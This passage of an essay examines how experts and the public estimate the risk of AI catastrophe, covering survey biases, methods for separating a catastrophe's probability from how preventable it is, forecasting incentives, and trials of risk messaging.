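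Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger doubts the available remedies but still gives a high estimate and works on the problem, which differs from Tom's response. Nobody can know, however, whether Hubinger's estimate would have been even higher if he had thought the problem easier to solve.

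News outlets reported Hubinger's estimate differently. He stated no condition in the post that Nolan quotes, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the figure as the risk "without proper safeguards", which would make it conditional. The headline of *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) seems to move the end date from about 2036 to 2030, though the article itself refers to the next decade. Anyone who collects researchers' estimates from the news could therefore be comparing estimates with different conditions and time frames.

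### Money, careers and technical disagreement

Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that employees at AI companies are more concerned the more senior they are. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Senior employees presumably have the most to gain from the sale, so if financial interest simply made people play down the danger, they should be the least concerned. But Marks was giving his own impression, and financial interest could also lead people to play up the danger if warnings make a company's products seem more powerful.

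The 2023 survey shows little sign of either effect. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Seniority also made little difference, with 56% of researchers with more than 10,000 citations giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. The survey covered the whole field, though, and employees of a few leading companies may differ from other researchers in industry.

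Reputation may matter more than money. Critch writes that in 2018 it was very hard to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement of extinction risk from AI, because they were afraid of looking weird. Bengio cites a related disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that the cautious thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Two scientists with the same private estimate could therefore report different figures if they disagree about whether overstating or understating the risk is worse.

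Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a panel of AI risk experts who answered anonymously over three rounds, partly to limit the influence of individual interests. If the same people gave higher estimates anonymously than under their own names, concerns about their reputations or employers would probably be influencing their public estimates.

Other researchers give low estimates because they doubt that AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In Field's survey, artificial general intelligence meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. Researchers with these views can give a low estimate even if they think people could not control such an AI.

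Rapid progress since then should have led some of these researchers to raise their estimates, as Bengio did. If a researcher once justified a low estimate by saying the danger was too far off, and now accepts that it is close but gives the same estimate for a new reason, the first reason may have been an excuse.

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, while their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The expected date had little direct bearing on the risk estimate, because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. The 2023 survey also included many new participants, which makes the two years harder to compare.

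### Who stays in the field

Selection could make researchers look biased even if none of them are. People usually join a field because they think its problem is important and that they can help solve it. Suppose there are four equally common types of young researcher, who differ in how dangerous they think unrestricted AI development is and how much of that risk they think safety research could remove. They join the safety field only if they expect its research to cut the risk by at least 5 percentage points.

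| Risk from unrestricted development | Share of the risk that research could remove | Expected reduction | Joins the safety field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 5 points | Yes |
| 10% | A tenth | 1 point | No |
| 50% | Half | 25 points | Yes |
| 50% | A tenth | 5 points | Yes |

Across all four types, pessimism about safety research is unrelated to the risk estimate. But among researchers who join the safety field, the pessimists all put the risk at 50%, while the optimists average 30%. A survey of the field would therefore seem to show that helplessness raises estimates. The researchers who stay out are all pessimistic about safety research and put the risk at 10%, while those who join are mostly optimistic and average 37%. Someone comparing these two groups might conclude that helplessness lowers estimates.

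The average estimate can also change because researchers who find the problem hopeless leave the field. It falls if they tend to have high estimates and rises if they tend to have low ones. To tell this effect apart from a real change of mind, surveyors would have to question the same people repeatedly, including those who leave. The table shows what they might find under each explanation.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
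|---|---|
| Helplessness discount | Researchers lower their estimates for unrestricted development after learning only that a remedy won't work |
| Despair | The same news makes them raise those estimates |
| Confidence in control | Low estimates go with trust in off switches and oversight, and rise when researchers see these fail |
| Career or financial interest | Researchers' estimates change when they move to a different employer or answer anonymously |
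| Technical disagreement | Estimates follow beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and change with new evidence about its abilities |
| Selection | The average changes as people join and leave, though no individual has changed their estimate |

AI Impacts finds its survey participants through recent publications, so it misses people who have stopped publishing. Coxon has decided to leave the AI industry, according to The New Indian Express. If enough people who share his fears do the same, the average estimate in the next survey could fall even if no one has become less worried.

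## Separating probability from tractability in expert elicitation

A surveyor who asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century leaves each expert to guess how much people will do to prevent one. Suppose two experts agree that the risk is 30% without an enforced international limit on AI and 5% with one. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of such a limit and answers 27.5%. The second thinks there is an 80% chance and answers 10%. A third agrees with both risk estimates but forgets to account for a possible limit, and answers 30%. Someone who saw only the three answers would think the experts disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

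Forecasters can forget to account for regulation when they estimate AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week discussion in spring 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. The participants discussed the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100. One of the worried participants lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, explaining, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made a slowdown seem more likely.

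### Asking for the parts

The remedy is to ask each expert for four estimates: the overall probability of catastrophe, P(C); the probability of preventive action, P(A); and the probability of catastrophe with and without that action, P(C|A) and P(C|not A). The last three determine what the first should be, by the formula for P(C).

Omar, an invented expert, puts the overall risk at 12%. He thinks there is a 40% chance of an enforced international limit, and that the risk would be 5% with the limit and 25% without it. His last three answers imply an overall estimate of

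0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.17,

which is 5 points higher than the one he gave.

The mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong. If Omar wants to keep his 12%, he could either lower his estimate for the case with no limit to about 17% or raise the chance of a limit to 65%. An interviewer should show him the mismatch, ask which answer he would change, and record his reason. If he raises the chance of a limit, he was probably assuming more prevention than he realised. If he lowers the no-limit estimate because "nobody could enforce one anyway", that looks like a helplessness discount.

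Rosenberg and colleagues used a weaker check. They asked for P(A), P(C|A) and P(C) and calculated P(C|not A) from them, so a set of answers failed only if it was impossible, for example because P(A) × P(C|A) exceeded P(C). Of 647 sets, they dropped six for this reason and seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Few sets failed, but Omar's would have passed too. The researchers would have recorded his estimate without the limit as 17%, although he would have said 25% if they had asked him for it.

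Even the full check can't detect a discount in someone whose answers are consistent with each other. A person who lowers both conditional estimates because they feel helpless, and then averages them correctly, will pass it.

### Saying exactly what counts as action

"Serious preventive action" could mean a treaty to one expert and a voluntary code to another. A better definition of this action (A) would be "By the end of 2030, the United States and China have ratified a treaty that limits the computing power used to train an AI model, and inspectors can enter data centres to check." Everything short of this counts as "not A", including strict national laws, so a surveyor who wants an estimate for unrestricted development has to ask for it separately.

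Small changes in wording or procedure can change people's estimates a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely the United States was to adopt policies from a list of 12. The median sceptic gave a 15% chance of at least four being adopted when participants had about ten minutes, and a 50% chance of at least five when they had about an hour. Adopting at least five policies means adopting at least four, so the second figure should have been no higher, unless the slightly different deadlines and wording mattered a great deal. If estimates of P(A) are this unstable, an overall estimate that depends on them will be too.

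The table shows the median answers for several measures people might take by 2030. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from each participant's other answers.

| Measure | Worried group: chance of measure | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of measure | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
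|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the 12 US policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Enforced international pause of six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| International safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Compulsory testing in the US before release | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

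The worried group thought the risk would be much lower if there were a pause or if alignment were solved, but gave each only a 5% chance. Their high estimates reflect more doubt that these remedies will arrive than that they would work. The sceptics expected most of these measures to make little difference. Their reasons included that people would probably solve the problem of controlling AI, and that AI experts underestimate how many safeguards there will be, so this expectation need not reflect helplessness. As in Field's survey, low estimates were associated with confidence that AI can be controlled.

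These figures don't show how much each measure would reduce the risk. Most participants seem to have considered what else would be true if the measure happened. For example, governments might agree to a pause only because AI had become alarming. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this problem with compulsory face masks. A forecaster may be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths if the government requires them, because governments are most likely to require them in a severe outbreak. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

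That version measures tractability, but it can't be used in the consistency check, which requires the probability of catastrophe in the worlds where action actually happens. Surveyors who want to measure tractability and check consistency have to ask both questions. They also need the estimate without action. If Omar corrected his overall estimate to 17%, subtracting his 5% would suggest that the limit removes 12 percentage points of risk. The right figure is 20, because his overall estimate already allows for a 40% chance of the limit.

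### Who answers, and in what order

Thinking about solutions might change how dangerous AI seems. Researchers can test this by asking a random half of the experts about the danger first and the other half about solutions first, with the same answer format for everyone. If the two groups gave different estimates of the danger from unrestricted development, the question order would have affected their judgement.

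Another safeguard is to have different experts estimate different parts of the problem. Computer scientists could estimate the risk without a treaty, while arms-control specialists estimate the chance that governments will sign one and whether inspectors could enforce it. The computer scientists would then have less reason to think about remedies. But nobody can estimate P(C|A) without knowing about both the danger and the treaty, so the two groups would still have to talk to each other.

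Several established methods have experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. In a Delphi study, they see a summary of the group's anonymous answers between rounds. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, begins with private judgements. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts revise their estimates privately after the discussion, and the organisers average them. IDEA's advantage for detecting a helplessness discount is that it keeps each person's answers from before and after the discussion. Imagining SHELF's impartial observer might help experts set aside their despair, but a group that shared a discount could easily agree on an estimate that was too low.

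A Delphi study of 272 experts came close to asking for both conditional estimates. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years "under current trajectories". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that if people took pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 remained above 5%. The phrase "current trajectories" is ambiguous because some experts may have included regulation they already expected. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

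About 170 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups, with superforecasters and subject experts initially kept apart. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, so Rosenberg and colleagues ran their smaller project the following year. That didn't narrow it much either, although both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. The two groups may therefore have disagreed about something that discussing AI doesn't settle, such as how much to trust theoretical arguments.

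The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) with 339 experts. Its monthly surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who has changed their mind. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

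The panel also answers conditional questions. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and separately estimated that, if they do, this would happen in 2050. The panel's estimates of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity are conditional on how fast AI develops, not on prevention. But the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. That probability is part of P(A), and the institute could follow up by asking for the risk of catastrophe with and without such a restriction.

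### Rewarding forecasts of extinction

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which discourages wishful thinking. A common method is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a forecast of r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is p therefore expects a penalty of

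p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²,

which is smallest when r = p. Honesty is the best policy.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to be penalized or collect a prize, so the first term disappears. That leaves (1 − p) × r², which is smallest when r = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore say that extinction is impossible, however likely they think it is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) also points out that feedback on such forecasts is slow. Even for a catastrophe with survivors, a forecaster may have to wait until 2100 to learn the result.

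*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait to learn the outcome by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to try hard to forecast accurately, their best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast the weather, share prices, Covid-19 cases and similar quantities a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for being close to the real outcome, a second for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and a third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of uncertainty, the reciprocal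 scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

This method is useful for research on helplessness because it gives people a reason to think carefully about a danger they can't affect. But it can't remove a bias that everybody shares. A forecaster who privately puts the risk at 30%, and expects the other team to say 15% because they feel helpless, will win by answering 15%. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong records, whom others will expect to be unbiased. This remedy is less reassuring for extinction, since nobody has a record of predicting it. Forecasts of nearer events don't clearly show whom to trust either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups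 underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Tournament organisers could ask each forecaster to give their own estimate and to predict the other team's. A forecaster who gave 30% and predicted 15% would show that they suspected the others were too optimistic, and could explain why.

### An experiment to find the discount

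Better questions would make experts' estimates easier to interpret, but wouldn't show whether helplessness had lowered them. To test that, researchers would have to vary how preventable a catastrophe seems while keeping the evidence about the danger the same.

All participants could read the same account of how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Half would then read an article saying that inspectors could reliably enforce a treaty limiting AI development, and half would read one saying that they could not. Everyone would then estimate the risk overall and the risk without a treaty. Before the reading, the researchers would ask participants how much they would welcome a treaty, to identify people like Nadia. Afterward, they would ask whether a treaty would work, to check that participants had believed the article.

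A helplessness discount would appear as a lower estimate without a treaty among people who had read that inspectors could not enforce one.

The effect may be small. If one in five people would have answered 30% but halved their answer because they felt helpless, and nobody else changed theirs, a group's average would fall by 3 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of people needed in each group is

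2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The expert panel is much too small, because an experiment that split its 339 members into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 7.6 points or more. The main experiment would therefore have to recruit from the public.

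Researchers could recruit fewer people by also asking for estimates before participants read the article. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, for example, about 390 people per group would be enough. But people who have just given a number may repeat it out of habit, as some of the audience at the Harvard talk may have done, and this could hide a discount.

A lower estimate could also come from people like Helen, who lean towards a high figure only while somebody can act on it. To separate this from denial, the researchers could tell a random half of each group, truthfully, that a government adviser would receive their answers. If people were giving higher estimates because the adviser might act on them, news that the treaty would fail should lower estimates more in the half told about the adviser. This design has four groups and compares two differences, each with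 its own random error, so the researchers would need about 2,180 people in each group, or 8,720 in all, to detect a 3-point gap between those differences. That is expensive but possible, since the megastudy of climate messages was larger.

### When the cure adds errors

Breaking a question into parts can make the answer worse. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on AI forecasting, reports a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 23.2% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. They also estimated the probability of each of six steps towards that outcome, and multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. These gaps, of 4.5 and 9.5 percentage points, are larger than the 3-point effect the experiment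 would test for.

The questions were part of the problem because people interpreted "alignment" differently, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first. Multiplying estimates also compounds small errors. If each of six estimates is 5% too low in relative terms, their product is 26% too low.

Splitting the risk only into worlds with and without action is safer because the overall estimate is a weighted average. If Omar's two conditional estimates are both 2 points too high, his overall estimate will also be 2 points too high. If his estimate of P(A) is off by 10 points, his overall estimate will be off by 2. The two cases also cover every possibility, so the calculation can't leave out a route to catastrophe, as a chain of steps can.

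Researchers would risk more error by adjusting experts' answers themselves. Suppose ten experts feel helpless and all put the risk from unrestricted development at 10%. An analyst suspects that helplessness has halved their estimates, so she doubles them to 20%. If only two of the ten had actually halved theirs, the average should have been 12%, and her correction would have replaced a figure 2 points too low with one 8 points too high. If some of the others had raised their estimates out of despair, her correction would be even further off.

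Until an experiment has measured the bias, organisers would do better to publish each expert's four figures unaltered, along with any mismatch and the expert's explanation of it. Readers who expect more or less prevention than the experts do could then substitute their own value of P(A).

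## Telling the public about AI risk without inviting denial or despair

Few members of the public will ever compare an expert's four estimates, because most people hear about AI risk from headlines, speeches and campaigns, which seldom state the assumptions behind an estimate. The usual advice to campaigners, drawn from research on fear appeals, is to pair a threat with something people can do about it. The meta-analyses of fear appeals give this advice some support, but mostly for effects on intentions and behaviour.

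Campaigners may want people to have an accurate idea of how likely a catastrophe is, or they may want people to act. These aims can conflict. An exaggerated estimate might bring more people to a march than an honest one, and someone who learns that experts disagree may decide to wait. A message can also achieve one aim without the other, so testing whether it gets people to act doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

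### Extinction, jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

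Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second-worst in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so some theme had to come last. The ranking doesn't show how many people any message would persuade. Warnings about extinction could rank last even if they would persuade 10 people in 100 to sign a petition and warnings about jobs would persuade 12.

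The ranking also doesn't show what people believe. Ruth, who thinks a catastrophe is likely and that nobody can prevent it, might well choose a message about jobs, because a petition seems more likely to save jobs than humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive. That may be true of some people, but the participants didn't say how likely they thought extinction was, so the results can't distinguish those in denial from people like Ruth.

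Trippenbach and colleagues also found no strong evidence that public concern about existential risk was growing. YouGov's more recent *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among American liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%).

Even the most compelling themes may not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues still argue that everyday worries can create public demand for measures that reduce AI risks in general. Compulsory safety testing might reduce several risks at once, but a campaign about jobs could instead lead to a retraining scheme that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. People who hear only about jobs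 also don't learn how likely a catastrophe is.

A stark warning can persuade a willing audience. Kestin and Soares found that after the Harvard talk, the share of people who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People's confidence in their probability estimates also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. If the aim is accuracy, this added confidence is a reason for caution, because an event of about an hour gives newcomers little reason to feel much surer about a question on which experts disagree so widely.

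### Three political speeches about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read one of three statements by an invented politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

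In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

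Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements did so. The optimistic statement's effect is easy to explain, since people who expect AI to create jobs have less reason to petition.

The balanced statement, which admitted uncertainty, made people want more intervention but also made them less willing to sign a petition. Almost all of the drop in signing came from the petition to promote AI, which lost 3.4 points. A campaigner who wanted more caution would have lost hardly any signatures by admitting uncertainty.

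The pessimistic statement comes closest to the standard advice because it paired a threat with a remedy. It increased demand for intervention but not the number of signatures. Perhaps readers felt less need to act themselves once a politician had promised to deal with the problem, much as Shepherd and Kay's participants left a complicated subject to the government.

The statements did not significantly change participants' estimates of the chance that they would lose their own job to automation or AI within five years. People can therefore change their minds about what the government should do without changing their estimate of their own risk. Participants' estimates for the whole workforce might have changed, but Battiston and colleagues asked for those only before showing the statements.

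The effects were also short-lived. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey a couple of months later, their policy preferences no longer depended on which statement they had read. Although more than 40% had said they would sign a petition, only about 3% did so on the website.

### Doom and efficacy in the climate trials

Researchers have run much larger tests of messages about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), 59,440 people in 63 countries received one of 11 interventions or read a passage of literature. One intervention was a message of doom. Readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas were told that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" (quoted in *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism*, a 2024 Resilience article by members of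 the research team).

The doom message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The information was a tip about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy, so alarm had made people more willing to share something others could do.

The message did not change average belief in climate change or support for climate policies. Belief was already about 86 on a 100-point scale, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. This is fairly good evidence that a frightening message does not generally cause denial. It is weaker evidence about helplessness, because readers may have kept any hopes they already had about solutions.

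However, the doom message reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. Some may have denied the danger, but others may have felt manipulated or distrusted such an extreme account.

In the same trial, an intervention about effective collective action raised belief in climate change even among sceptics. This result fits a helplessness discount rather better, since we would expect it if some sceptics had doubted the problem because it seemed unsolvable. But an intervention that made climate change feel closer to home also raised sceptics' belief, so relief from helplessness isn't the only possible explanation. Vlasceanu and colleagues also had to estimate people's initial belief, because they had not measured it beforehand.

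People who read the doom message also did less of a tedious task that paid for real trees. In the Resilience article, the researchers take this as a sign that doom messages demoralise people. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may just have run short of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after an adjustment for time.

If doom does discourage effort, telling people that their actions work may not be enough to motivate them. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 Americans. Some participants learned how much various actions, such as driving less, would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. This reliably raised their estimates of how much good the actions do, but did not consistently make them intend to act. Exercises in which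 people imagined the future motivated action better.

A person can accept that driving less reduces emissions and still see that one driver makes almost no difference to the climate. Messages about what people can achieve together may therefore work better than messages about individual action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions among 31,324 Americans, who had opportunities to support climate campaigns. The most consistently effective intervention combined examples of successful collective action with the emotional rewards of taking part, such as friendship. It increased public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to join a march, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6.

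Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to find which parts of this intervention mattered. Efficacy and positive emotion each contributed, and they worked better together than either did alone. An intervention that paired efficacy with threat and injustice was less effective. This seems to count against the standard advice, but the interventions differed in many other ways, and a fair test would compare the same threat with and without a remedy.

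An intervention meant to arouse a sense of loss, about pollution spoiling America's "sacred" landscapes, did about as well as the hopeful one on collective efficacy and increased donations the most.

The efficacy message may have succeeded partly because it closely matched the test. Participants learned that sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching all help, and then had the chance to do those things or promise to do them. Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues detected no difference between any intervention and the control group, though only about a quarter of participants had returned.

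Efficacy messages could also reassure people too much. In a small climate study with 161 participants, videos meant to increase efficacy may have reduced participants' sense of urgency. Some loss of urgency is reasonable if a remedy works, but not if people just assume somebody will use it.

Most of these trials measured what people did or planned to do, and none measured the probability people assigned to a catastrophe. Many of the effects were also small, as in Voelkel and colleagues' test of the most-cited climate messages.

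### Why not exaggerate the remedy?

The wording of the efficacy intervention, published in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, is not a good model for honest communication. Participants who doubted that donations to activists help were told "Wrong!" and then "Activism works!", though activism works only sometimes. The passage on marches called the whole group's power "inexhaustible", which is not true of any group.

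Such exaggeration could go wrong with AI, though a campaigner might defend it as a way to correct the helplessness discount. On this view, people like Tom, who can't believe in a danger that nobody can stop, may need to hear that stopping it would be easy. The following example, which also uses invented numbers, illustrates the problem.

Suppose the best available evidence supports a 30% risk without an international limit on AI, a 5% risk with one, and a 10% chance that governments will agree on it. The overall risk is then 27.5%. Tom thinks that nothing would help and has discounted the danger, so he puts the risk at 15% whatever anyone does. A campaigner convinces him that a limit would work and that governments are 80% likely to adopt it. The discount disappears, and his estimate for the risk without a limit rises to 30%, as it should. But his overall estimate is now

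0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

The exaggeration corrected one of his beliefs but made his overall estimate less accurate. He may also conclude that governments don't need his help. If he later finds out how unlikely the agreement was, he will have good reason to distrust what the campaigner says about the danger too.

Even after an honest message, people who feel helpless might still underestimate the risk, because a remedy that governments will probably never adopt offers little comfort. That would be a real drawback, but the campaigner would still have no right to replace one false belief with another. An experiment could at least measure how much people still underestimate the risk.

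People can also make AI risk sound easier to reduce than it is without saying anything false. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI are not fixed, because they depend on what developers and governments choose to do. "With the right choices", he writes, "we can make them very small". This is a conditional estimate, close to P(C|A), and a hurried reader could mistake it for an estimate of the overall risk.

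Others dispute the conditional estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. A message that quoted only Amodei would make the problem sound easier than many informed people think it is.

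### Six weeks or three days

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

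The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic had delayed one training run but not stopped its research, so much of the work towards more capable models could continue.

Six weeks is a long time to give up in a close race, but it may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The figure of two or three days measures only the postponement. The delay could reduce the risk by more than that figure suggests if Anthropic uses the time to make its model much harder to steal, but it could achieve very little if the improvements fail.

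A delay's length does not reliably predict its effect. Amodei also proposed a waiting period before companies can use a new model to help develop more capable ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland expects that if the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week delay. He expects a 60- to 90-day wait to postpone it by about two months. All these estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

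A campaigner who wanted to give people hope could truthfully write that a leading company had delayed its next model by six weeks. Most readers would probably take this to mean that the danger was six weeks further away. To avoid misleading them, the campaigner would have to add that the estimated effect was two or three days, and explain why that estimate might be wrong. A fatalist who mentioned only the estimate would also mislead readers, because it leaves out the work on security and alignment.

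### A message that researchers could test

An honest message should state a probability and its assumptions, then describe what people could do and how uncertain the effect would be. It should mention more than one measure, because people like Nadia may reject a warning if they think accepting it commits them to a halt in AI development.

Researchers could give half of their participants the whole message below and the other half only its first paragraph. Everyone would then estimate the risk of catastrophe twice, once overall and once assuming no further restrictions, rate their worry, and have a chance to write to a representative. If the paragraphs about remedies raised the second estimate, they might have reduced a helplessness discount. Participants should also answer questions about what they read, so that researchers can check whether they understood the evidence.

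The probabilities in the message are the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from 2026.

> In 2026, the median expert in one survey put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts disagree widely, and these figures are judgements rather than measurements. They may already allow for some future precautions, so the risk could be higher if people take fewer than the experts expect. Companies can slow down and improve their security, and governments can require independent testing and negotiate international limits. Some steps will achieve less than they seem to. When Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks, one group of forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, although the extra time may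 also make the model safer. An enforced international agreement might do much more, but governments may never agree on one, and nobody knows how well it would work. You can ask your representatives which of these measures they support. One letter probably won't change a law, but many letters might.
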